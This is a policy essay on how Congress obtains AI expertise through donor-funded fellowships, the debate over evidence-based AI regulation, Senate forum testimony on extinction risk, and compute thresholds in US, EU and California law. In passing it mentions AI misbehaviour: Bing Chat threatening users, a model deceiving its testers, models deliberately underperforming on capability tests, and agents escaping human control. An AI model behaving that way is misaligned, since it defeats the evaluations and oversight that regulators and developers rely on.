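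The sources of Horizon's money are still hard to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page drawn from tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants for 2022 to 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million of it. Nearly 60 per cent came through organisations such as the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from donors whom the filings usually don't identify. Moskovitz and Tuna's share could therefore be from about two-fifths to almost all of the total.

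Horizon now also funds other programmes. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a page in a grants database, lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). In 2023, Zwetsloot and Levine both cited TechCongress and AAAS as other groups that pay for congressional fellows. The grants are small, but they mean these programmes are no longer wholly separate from Horizon as sources of expertise.

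In 2023, most objections to Horizon came from people who wanted stricter rules on the AI already in use. By 2025, the complaint came from a conservative newspaper, the Washington Examiner, and concerned chip exports. Its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that two had worked on export controls. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about both export controls and effective altruism.

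In September 2026, senior Trump officials attacked effective altruism while arguing against AI regulation. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Department of War post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". Horizon's recruiting notice that summer listed the same department among its alumni's employers. Officials who dislike the movement may not know which of their staff came through a programme it helped to fund, or they may find those people useful.

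### Did a fellow change a bill?

No public evidence shows that a Horizon fellow changed the text of an AI bill. The most suggestive case is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and his office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. But Banks could have reached that position without a fellow's help, since many national security conservatives want to keep advanced chips from China.

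To trace a change in a bill to a fellow, an outsider would need successive drafts or an aide willing to say who suggested which clause. Aides rarely discuss who drafted what, so an office's silence proves little. Horizon's own account of the programme doesn't rule out influence either, since an office can direct a fellow to draft a bill. An early Open Philanthropy page listed drafting legislation and educating members among the fellows' tasks.

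TechCongress alumni are more open about their work. Lars Erik Schonander, who came from the Foundation for American Innovation, told Roll Call that he helped the Senate Small Business Committee craft proposals to renew a research programme for small firms. His account is self-reported and doesn't concern AI, but it shows that fellows can help write law.

Critics worried more about the fellows' influence on what Congress pays attention to than on the wording of bills, and influence on attention is harder to test. Nobody has compared offices that hosted fellows with similar offices that didn't. Members still talk most about China, jobs and children, so if the fellows did push Congress towards long-term risk, the effect was too weak to show in what members talk about.

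The clearest attempt to influence legislation that Politico's article describes came from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, rather than from a fellow. In April 2023 he emailed several people a proposal for licensing advanced AI that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional aides from both parties. He asked them to keep it off the public internet because, according to RAND, it wasn't final. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, though RAND said funders had no influence over its conclusions. Alstott later testified to a Senate panel, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had deepened his own fear of AI. Romney went on to sponsor the bill on AI and weapons of mass destruction. Alarming a senator through public testimony may have more effect than working for one for a year as a fellow.

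### Paying experts from public funds

Britain pays more of its AI experts directly. The government has exempted its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it can compete for technical staff. The institute's experts work for the state, and no outside donor chooses them. They can still leave for a company that pays more, and those who hope to return to the industry may still be lenient with it. Britain also encourages people from industry to spend a year in government, which raises the same question about loyalty as the American fellowships.

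The institute is part of the executive, so it's a better model for CAISI, the American testing body, than for Congress. Germany is a closer comparison with OTA, because its parliament has kept its equivalent office. That office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared.

Several proposals would give Congress more experts of its own. Zach Graves, also of the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates that a new OTA would cost nearly $100 million a year and thinks it would have to serve a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could revive it by funding it.

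The Brennan Center would instead add a hub of about 100 specialists to GAO's technology team. They would find outside experts, check them for conflicts of interest and keep a record of their advice, so that it wasn't lost when an aide left. The hub would begin with subjects on which the parties hadn't yet taken fixed positions. In 2023 the Brennan Center considered AI regulation one of them, though it would be harder to begin there now. The Brennan Center calls the cost modest without giving a figure, and cites GAO's estimate that GAO saves the government many times its own budget. That estimate covers all of GAO's audits, so it doesn't show what advice on AI would save.

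Congress could also hire more committee staff, raise pay or lift the cap on permanent staff in a House member's office. Even $100 million is a tiny share of federal spending, so cost alone doesn't explain why Congress hasn't acted. Kosar says this is because voters already think Congress has too many staff, and few members want to argue otherwise. In the next campaign, an opponent can attack a member for voting for a bigger congressional budget, but members win no votes for avoiding mistakes through good advice. Fellows whom Congress doesn't have to pay may also make the shortage easier to tolerate. Zwetsloot himself has said he hopes that programmes like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary.

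Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting a fellow to work only on AI in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reports that no other House member appears to have an aide in their own office who covers only AI. But Moran doesn't sit on the committees that handle the main AI bills, and technical knowledge usually reaches members' offices through committee staff, most of whom the majority party hires. If the Republicans lose the House in November, the Democrats will choose most of the committees' AI experts, and some of the aides researchers have briefed over the past two years will lose their jobs.

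## How much evidence is enough to act

A congressional office with a good technical adviser still has to decide how sure it must be before it backs a rule. If Congress waits until a danger has hurt people, it will know what to regulate and will write few pointless rules. But the first clear case of catastrophic failure may be irreversible. If Congress acts on forecasts, it may act in time, or it may use up its effort on a danger that never arises and miss a real one.

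Suppose a rule would cost companies $2 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.4 per cent, even if no such accident has ever happened. But using this calculation requires estimating the chance of an accident and knowing that the rule would halve it, and this is where people can disagree. As the extinction surveys showed, estimates of small probabilities change enormously with the format of the question, so a calculation that relies on one can support almost any conclusion.

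### The argument over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk. That month, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The seventeen signatories, all academics, thought a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

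They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Restricting a chatbot achieves little if it tells a would-be poisoner only what he could have found online in a minute, but the added danger is real if it gets him past a step where untrained people usually fail. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible future conditions, such as a model with a specific dangerous ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about which conditions will arise could still agree on how to respond to them.

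Bommasani and colleagues never defined "highly committal" or said how high the standard should be. They also favoured early-warning systems and thought a registry of capable models might help, so they weren't arguing for doing nothing. But an opponent of any AI bill could quote the sentence about standards and leave out the rest. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five days after the statement's date and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", though nothing shows that the statement influenced him.

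Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied the following February, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that a shortage of evidence can also be a reason to regulate. They separated substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accepted that a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but process regulation can help supply the missing evidence, as a nutrition label tells people what they are eating.

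Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, its AI Safety Institute.

They argued that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. A run of successes is also weak evidence that a rare failure won't happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Lawyers often advise companies not to put hazards in writing, because a plaintiff might find the document. A developer that investigates thoroughly may therefore create evidence against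 itself, while one that doesn't can honestly claim to know of no danger.

Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. They pointed out that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had undisclosed company ties. The statement should have disclosed them, but they don't make its argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks because large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer by 1965, and the industry was casting doubt on those findings. Researchers who warn about loss of control have no comparable body of findings.

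Some of the 15 measures are more burdensome than a food label. Registration costs little, but an outside assessment of an unreleased model takes skilled staff and secure access, and it could delay the release. Another measure would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which comes close to setting a standard of conduct. Casper and colleagues answer that the leading developers had already promised to carry out even the most burdensome measures. This is a good answer for those companies, but it is weak for a small firm that has made no such promise.

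By July 2025 the seventeen signatories, with three new co-authors, had moved much closer to their critics. They now accepted that industries had used appeals to evidence to delay action, and they disclosed their company ties. They recommended that governments require major AI companies to publish more about their safety practices, and that the law protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Five of them also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto.

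Both groups therefore want governments to collect more evidence, partly through legal requirements. The remaining dispute is over rules that stop an activity, such as a licence, a ban or an order to halt training. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* is little help to anyone who wants such a rule now, because Casper and colleagues concede that ignorance may be a reason to wait.

### Two statements to the Senate

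Senators had heard both answers to that harder question in 2023. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine private AI Insight Forums with more than 150 experts. The eighth, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". Its seventeen participants included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the investor Martin Casado. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer asked them to consider "what guardrails, if any" the long-term dangers called for. He set aside one hour for the risks and one for solutions.

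According to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), only two senators other than the hosts came to any of the session, but the room was fuller than usual with guests and congressional staff. Most offices that learned anything from the discussion probably learned it from an aide.

Schumer began by giving each participant 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the probabilities that AGI would end in disaster or turn out well. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a double-digit figure. He told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered, since the odds of a coin flip and of Russian roulette were both unacceptable. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, preferred not to give a number and said the risk was comparable to other hypothetical, unproven ones.

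Russell rejected the question because the outcome, unlike the weather, depends on what people decide. He also said that the participants who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. That is one participant's impression, and Russell had himself signed a public call to pause AI training. Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen signatories of 2024, later objected to such estimates for a different reason. In a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, he and Sayash Kapoor call the probability of an AGI disaster meaningless because nobody has past data to calibrate it.

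In his written statement, Bourgon (2023) claimed that developers would probably soon build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. If they did so with anything like current understanding, he expected people to lose control of it and thought the most likely outcome was extinction. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It judged that humanity was nowhere near solving this problem.

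Bourgon's evidence was mostly expert opinion and analogy. He cited the rapid progress of language models, the growing number of researchers who expected human-level AI within a decade, and the way programs had overtaken people at chess. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, on how poorly developers understand the systems they train. Many researchers would accept Hinton's point, but the inference that we will therefore lose control of these systems is much more contested. Bourgon supported it largely with MIRI's own experience of more than a decade of alignment research. He acknowledged that existing systems posed no existential threat and that technical progress is hard to forecast.

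Bourgon asked for a federal office with the power to license frontier development. Until that office existed, companies would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the AI Safety Institute, which could halt development in a national security emergency. He also wanted a registry of advanced chips, more money to enforce export controls, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

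In a footnote, he warned that President Biden's recent executive order required companies to report the tests they ran but might not require them to run any, so a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing. Casper and colleagues later made a similar point about legal advice. The point is useful to anyone drafting a disclosure rule, whatever they think about extinction.

Omaar (2023) mainly argued that talk of "God-like AI" frightens people without informing them. As evidence, she cited the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. People feared, both before and after physicists switched it on, that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It didn't, and Omaar thought halting the research over such a possibility would have been misguided. She also cited a survey suggesting that it was no longer clear which AI disaster scenarios experts considered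 most plausible.

She wrote that some experts were worried and others weren't, and that policymakers couldn't know which group was right. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would agree on a definition of AGI, design tests for it and plan what to do if someone built it. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to the institute. She didn't tell the senators to ignore the risk or to reject all regulation.

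The collider is a poor comparison for AI in one respect. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays with more energy than the machine would produce had struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. AI developers have no similar natural experiment to point to. Omaar chose a false alarm from history, and Casper and colleagues chose two dangers that proved real, but these examples don't show how often warnings about a new technology are right.

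Her institute would have helped produce evidence, but a developer could have chosen not to take part. It was also designed to recognise AGI once AGI existed, which may be too late to do much if Bourgon is right. If he is wrong, his licences and coalition would delay useful products for years.

The two statements differ over who has to prove what. Omaar wanted to establish whether the threat was real before deciding on a response, while Bourgon wanted broad scientific agreement that the technology was safe before anyone built it. When experts disagree, the side with the burden of proof usually loses, so deciding who carries that burden settles much of the policy before anyone looks at the evidence.

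### What the Senate and the House wrote down

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer said he thought everyone could agree that government must "create and enforce guardrails" for long-term risks as well as for bias and misinformation. He also said the federal government should help alignment research happen quickly. Probably not everyone did agree. A year later, Casado argued that government should keep to its existing rules until it understood AI's marginal risks.

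Rounds told reporters that the group was considering "five or six" bills but wouldn't name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Two weeks later, Axios' *AI Insight Forums in review* (2023) concluded that Congress's plans for handling AI were hardly clearer than they had been six months earlier.

The four senators of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their policy roadmap in May 2024. They listed the doomsday session as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The table compares the main requests from the two statements with the result.

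| Request in December 2023 | What appeared in the roadmap | What the senators left to committees |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for frontier development (Bourgon) | No licence | Whether to create a risk regime based on what systems can do |
| Compulsory tests, with power to halt development (Bourgon) | Encouragement to companies to test; support for funding the AI Safety Institute | When to require a test before release |
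| A registry of advanced chips (Bourgon) | No registry | Whether security mechanisms built into chips are feasible |
| More money to enforce export controls (Bourgon) | Support for better software and enough staff | The funding itself |
| A coalition to hold back smarter-than-human AI (Bourgon) | No such coalition | Authority for agreements on AI with allies; joint research institutes |
| An institute to define and detect AGI (Omaar) | No institute; acknowledgement that experts disagree on the definition | Defining AGI and estimating its likelihood and risks |

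The senators addressed both speakers' subjects but adopted almost none of their remedies. They supported funding for existing agencies and referred every question about compulsory measures to committees, using verbs such as "consider" and "explore". They could be specific when they agreed, as with their target of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation. The overlaps don't prove that either statement influenced them, since other participants raised some of the same ideas.

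On AGI, the senators asked committees to work out how likely and how dangerous it was, and then to base policy on the answer. This is close to Omaar's order of work, but without her institute. It also left committee aides, few of whom had the time or training, to answer a question that had divided seventeen experts. Where tests couldn't yet measure what a system can do, the senators suggested that committees look for a temporary substitute, so they avoided the mistake of treating poor measurement as a reason to do nothing.

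The House task force on AI, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, reported in December 2024. It consulted experts for almost a year and produced 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024). One of its principles was to proceed in small steps. NetChoice, a technology trade group that welcomed this approach, quotes Obernolte as calling it "foolish" to think Congress understood AI well enough to deal with it in a single large law.

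Claims Journal (2024) reported that Obernolte also wanted Congress to concentrate on "regulating outcomes" instead of defining AI. Like relying on constituents' complaints, this suits fraud better than loss of control. To apply it to loss of control, an aide has to find some earlier outcome to regulate, such as a model deceiving its testers, and the case for acting on that outcome again rests partly on a forecast.

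The Center for AI Policy, which was lobbying for binding safety rules, praised much of the report but complained that the word "catastrophic" appeared only once in 273 pages, in a footnote, and that the task force had not discussed AI agents that escape human control. A word count can mislead, since the senators covered similar ground in milder language when they requested an estimate of AGI's dangers. Omitting control is more serious, because a committee aide who relied on the House report would not have learned that the question was open. Obernolte was cautious but not permanently opposed to legislation, and eighteen months later he and Lori Trahan released their draft federal framework for frontier models.

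### How the International AI Safety Report handles doubt

In her statement, Omaar expressed doubts about a plan that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a month earlier. The plan was for an expert body on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. She warned that research on AI safety was so young that such a body might find only "a brittle consensus in a thin research environment".

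Sunak's plan became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Bommasani and Casper contributed to the January 2025 edition, along with more than 90 other experts. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of the report's advisory panel.

That edition didn't force a consensus among its experts. It separated risks that were already causing harm, including scams, sexual images made without consent and biased decisions, from those for which the evidence was partial. The second group included large job losses, AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control. It said officials faced an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove unnecessary and late action may leave people exposed.

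The 2026 edition, published that February, has the same basic design. For each risk, the experts set out what has changed, where evidence is missing and what makes the decision hard for policymakers, but they don't recommend particular laws. The evidence on cyberattacks had become firmer, because criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI in their operations. The experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, and reported wide disagreement about future systems.

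The entry on biological weapons shows how much this leaves to the reader. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. One committee aide could point out that nobody had shown the models would help, and another that the developers were worried enough to act. Both would have understood the finding correctly, but they would give their chair different advice.

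This format mostly answers Omaar's worry about a brittle consensus, because the experts publish their disagreements. It also gives Bommasani and his co-authors the regular, independent review they wanted. It does less to address Casper's complaint about biased evidence, since the experts still depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The experts can't settle how much evidence is enough, because that depends on how a society weighs the harm of a needless rule against the harm of a late one. Timing is also a limit, since the 2026 edition came out months before that summer's AI incidents, which gave Congress a new kind of evidence.

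Congress could take up the 2024 proposal for a blueprint and decide in advance which test result would trigger which duty. Legislators who disagree about the future might still agree on that. But the aide who drafts the clause will have to choose whether the duty applies when "the tests show that the model can help" or when "the tests cannot rule it out", and that choice brings back most of the disagreement.

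## How a technical measure becomes a legal threshold

A clause that imposes a duty on AI developers has to specify which systems it covers, but people who work on AI don't agree on what counts as AI. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compares the definitions researchers prefer with those in policy documents. In the first of two surveys in 2019, 98 AI researchers judged whether each of six technologies was based on AI. Ninety-three per cent agreed at least somewhat that Apple's voice assistant Siri was, compared with 80 per cent for automated licence plate readers, 74 per cent for software that compares police booking photos, 11 per cent for infrared cameras and none for binoculars. They were most divided over the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60 per cent considered AI.

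Eighteen of the researchers also wrote their own definition of AI, and thirteen of those described it by how well a system performs a specified task or reasons by set rules, without comparing it to a person. Eighteen is a very small sample, and the two people who sorted the answers disagreed at first about nearly half of them. The second survey offered 86 researchers four ready-made definitions, and 65 per cent preferred one that didn't depend on likeness to people.

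Krafft and colleagues then read 40 documents on AI policy and ethics. Of the definitions they found, 57 per cent compared AI with human thought or behaviour. A House of Commons committee, for instance, described software that would "simulate elements of human behaviour". Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Companies and campaign groups wrote some of the 40, so this isn't strictly a comparison between researchers and officials.

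The choice of definition affects what a law covers. Earlier work on Seattle by some of the same researchers found that city employees didn't regard licence plate readers as AI. Such an employee could run a plate-reader programme without realising that a new AI law applied to it. Krafft and colleagues feared that definitions based on human likeness would draw attention to future machines and away from those already in use. Their argument is a little weaker now that chatbots do much of what people do, but it still applies to plate readers, which don't resemble people.

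They recommended the OECD's definition, which covers systems that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This includes the plate reader, but also thousands of ordinary products. That breadth is useful in a law on discrimination, but a law on frontier AI needs a further test to pick out a handful of models. Drafters have mostly relied on the amount of computation used to train them.

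### Why researchers proposed counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the fullest defence of using it in law. Models trained with more compute tend to make smaller errors in prediction, models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. These relationships are all approximate, and Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

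They still prefer training compute as a starting point because it is easy to check. Developers already have to estimate it before training to budget for chips, and a cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. It is also hard to avoid the law by using less compute, because a developer using the same methods would get a worse model.

The measure also spares small developers. At the chip rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. Few universities or start-ups could spend the larger sum on a single run.

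Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve only as a first filter. A developer above the compute threshold would notify the government and test its model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before doing a full risk assessment.

### How the numbers entered the law

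Few researchers had proposed such thresholds before governments began to adopt them. A July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, which Heim and Koessler cite, gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a possible threshold. President Biden's executive order used the same number that October. Jeff Alstott of RAND had shared his licensing proposal with congressional aides in spring 2023, and Politico later reported that RAND had helped draft the order's reporting requirements. This suggests how the idea reached the White House, but it doesn't establish who chose the number.

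The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report their training plans, security measures and test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, although in practice chips run well below their maximum speed.

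The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The threshold was unchanged in the text of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Amendments that took effect that day postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission has been able to investigate and fine the developers of such models since 2 August.

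California again used a threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, the frontier AI law it passed in 2025. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law or order | Threshold | Does fine-tuning count? | Who can change the number | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | Not specified | The Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
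| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Yes, if done before release | The European Commission | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Yes | The state legislature | In force |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one because European negotiators wanted to cover the best models of the day, while the White House was preparing for the next generation. According to Heim and Koessler, as of July 2024 one model available in Europe had officially passed 10^25 and outsiders estimated that a few others had, but no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26.

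Researchers disagree even more when they propose outright limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would ban models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. The loosest limit is a thousand times the strictest, so an aide who asks researchers where the danger starts will get different answers.

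### A worked example

A developer can estimate training compute from the number of parameters in a model and the number of tokens it is trained on. Parameters are the model's adjustable values, and tokens are pieces of text, often parts of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

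Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the European threshold but 36 per cent of the American one. The example is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, which the Austrian regulator RTR puts at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Such a model falls into the EU's systemic-risk class, but its developer would not have had to report it under the general threshold in Biden's order.

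A developer can use the same formula to work out how much data it can train on before a duty applies. A model with 400 billion parameters would cross the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens and the American one after about 42 trillion. The formula is approximate, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the developer counts only those. But a 10 per cent error wouldn't move the example across either threshold. Precision matters more near a threshold, where a developer could also trim its data slightly to stay below it.

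### What the count misses

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at Cohere, became the best-known critic of compute thresholds in 2024. In passages quoted by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that she had paid too little attention to the limited role they proposed for thresholds. Their reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, because testing can show that they need no further safeguards, but less well for dangerous models below it, which nobody would be required to test.

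Better training methods will make such models more common. Suppose progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. An equally capable version of the model in the example would need 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 4 × 10^24 after two. The second figure is below the EU threshold. The EU's drafters allowed for this by letting the Commission classify a smaller model as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, after considering other criteria such as the number of users. SB 53 contains no similar power to cover a model below 10^26 FLOP.

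Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is another way to get more ability from less training. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes only 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A recital in the EU Act, which helps to interpret the law, also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. If the 400-billion-parameter model wrote a tenth of the small model's data, that would add about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and leave the total well under the threshold. If it wrote all of the data, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the small model would be covered. The recital doesn't mention the much larger amount of compute used to train the large model. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

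A developer can also improve a model's answers without more training by giving it more computation when someone uses it, which is called inference. The model can then work through a problem for longer, or produce many answers and select the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold laws and found that none based a duty on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of a model's performance should include it. But the amount depends on what each customer asks and is willing to pay for, so nobody can know it before release. A drafter who added inference to the total would lose the main advantage of counting training compute, which is that a developer can calculate it in advance.

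Lawmakers went further than Heim and Koessler recommended on fine-tuning, the training that adapts a model after its first large run, called pre-training. Heim and Koessler wanted the law to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the compute and developers repeated it so often that recalculating the total each time would be a burden. They accepted that all the improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggested that regulators could set the threshold lower to leave a margin. The EU recital and SB 53 both count fine-tuning, but the recital counts it only until the model's release, so a customer who later fine-tunes the model for hacking would not add to its developer's total.

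Counting compute used after pre-training looks wiser now than it did in 2024. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each new GPT model had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and continuing the trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on improving the model after pre-training. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the more capable model.

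Epoch AI's finding is an outside estimate and covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, so a law that counted all of a developer's research would probably have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. Before GPT-6 came out, Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had learned how to scale up the later stages. GPT-5 may therefore be an exception, but it shows that training compute can fall from one flagship model to the next while ability rises.

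### Who can change the number

Researchers warned from the start that any fixed number would become outdated, so drafters included ways to update it. Biden's order set 10^26 as a temporary figure and required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. Trump revoked the order before the department had finished a rule to replace that figure. The EU Act lets the Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require Parliament to pass a new law. SB 53 is the least flexible, because a state department must recommend updates each year but only the legislature can change the definition.

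Whether regulators should raise or lower the compute threshold depends on what has changed. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because a smaller run can produce the same capabilities. They might raise it if tests show that the models above it pose little danger. Cheaper chips let more small firms train models above the threshold, which increases the cost of regulation but doesn't make a model of a given size any more dangerous. Heim and Koessler think the EU's drafters may have confused these effects, because the Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to amend the threshold.

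The politics in Europe has been mostly about cost. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a way for developers to contest their classification. The Commission planned to brief national governments that September. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. A power to change the threshold quickly is of limited use if officials don't want to take responsibility for changing it.

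Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that a formula would adjust automatically, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model. But then a company's duties would depend on what its competitors had trained, which it might not know. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests regular meetings of an expert panel instead. This would bring in better technical judgement, but the panel would face the same argument over whether to give more weight to danger or to cost.

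### Testing revenue or capability instead

Revenue is even easier to check than compute, since companies already report it to tax authorities and have it audited. But it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance and has little to do with the danger of its models. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell would fall below any revenue threshold, however powerful its model. SB 53 uses revenue to determine which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. It defines frontier developers by training compute, so a rich retailer that only buys AI services is outside the law.

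Counting users has a similar weakness, because a model has no public users before its release and a few hostile users could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which makes sense when harm grows with the audience. For AI models, Heim and Koessler think the number of users could be a useful supplement to compute.

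Capability tests are closer to what legislators worry about. Testing whether a model can break into a network tells them more about the danger of a cyberattack than counting the operations used to train it. But a developer can't run the test until the model exists. A failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, because a different prompt or better tools might bring it out. Companies could also choose easy tests, and a model might deliberately perform badly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects capability tests as the main threshold for these reasons and because they can't cover every danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute and capability thresholds as tools with different functions that can't replace each other.

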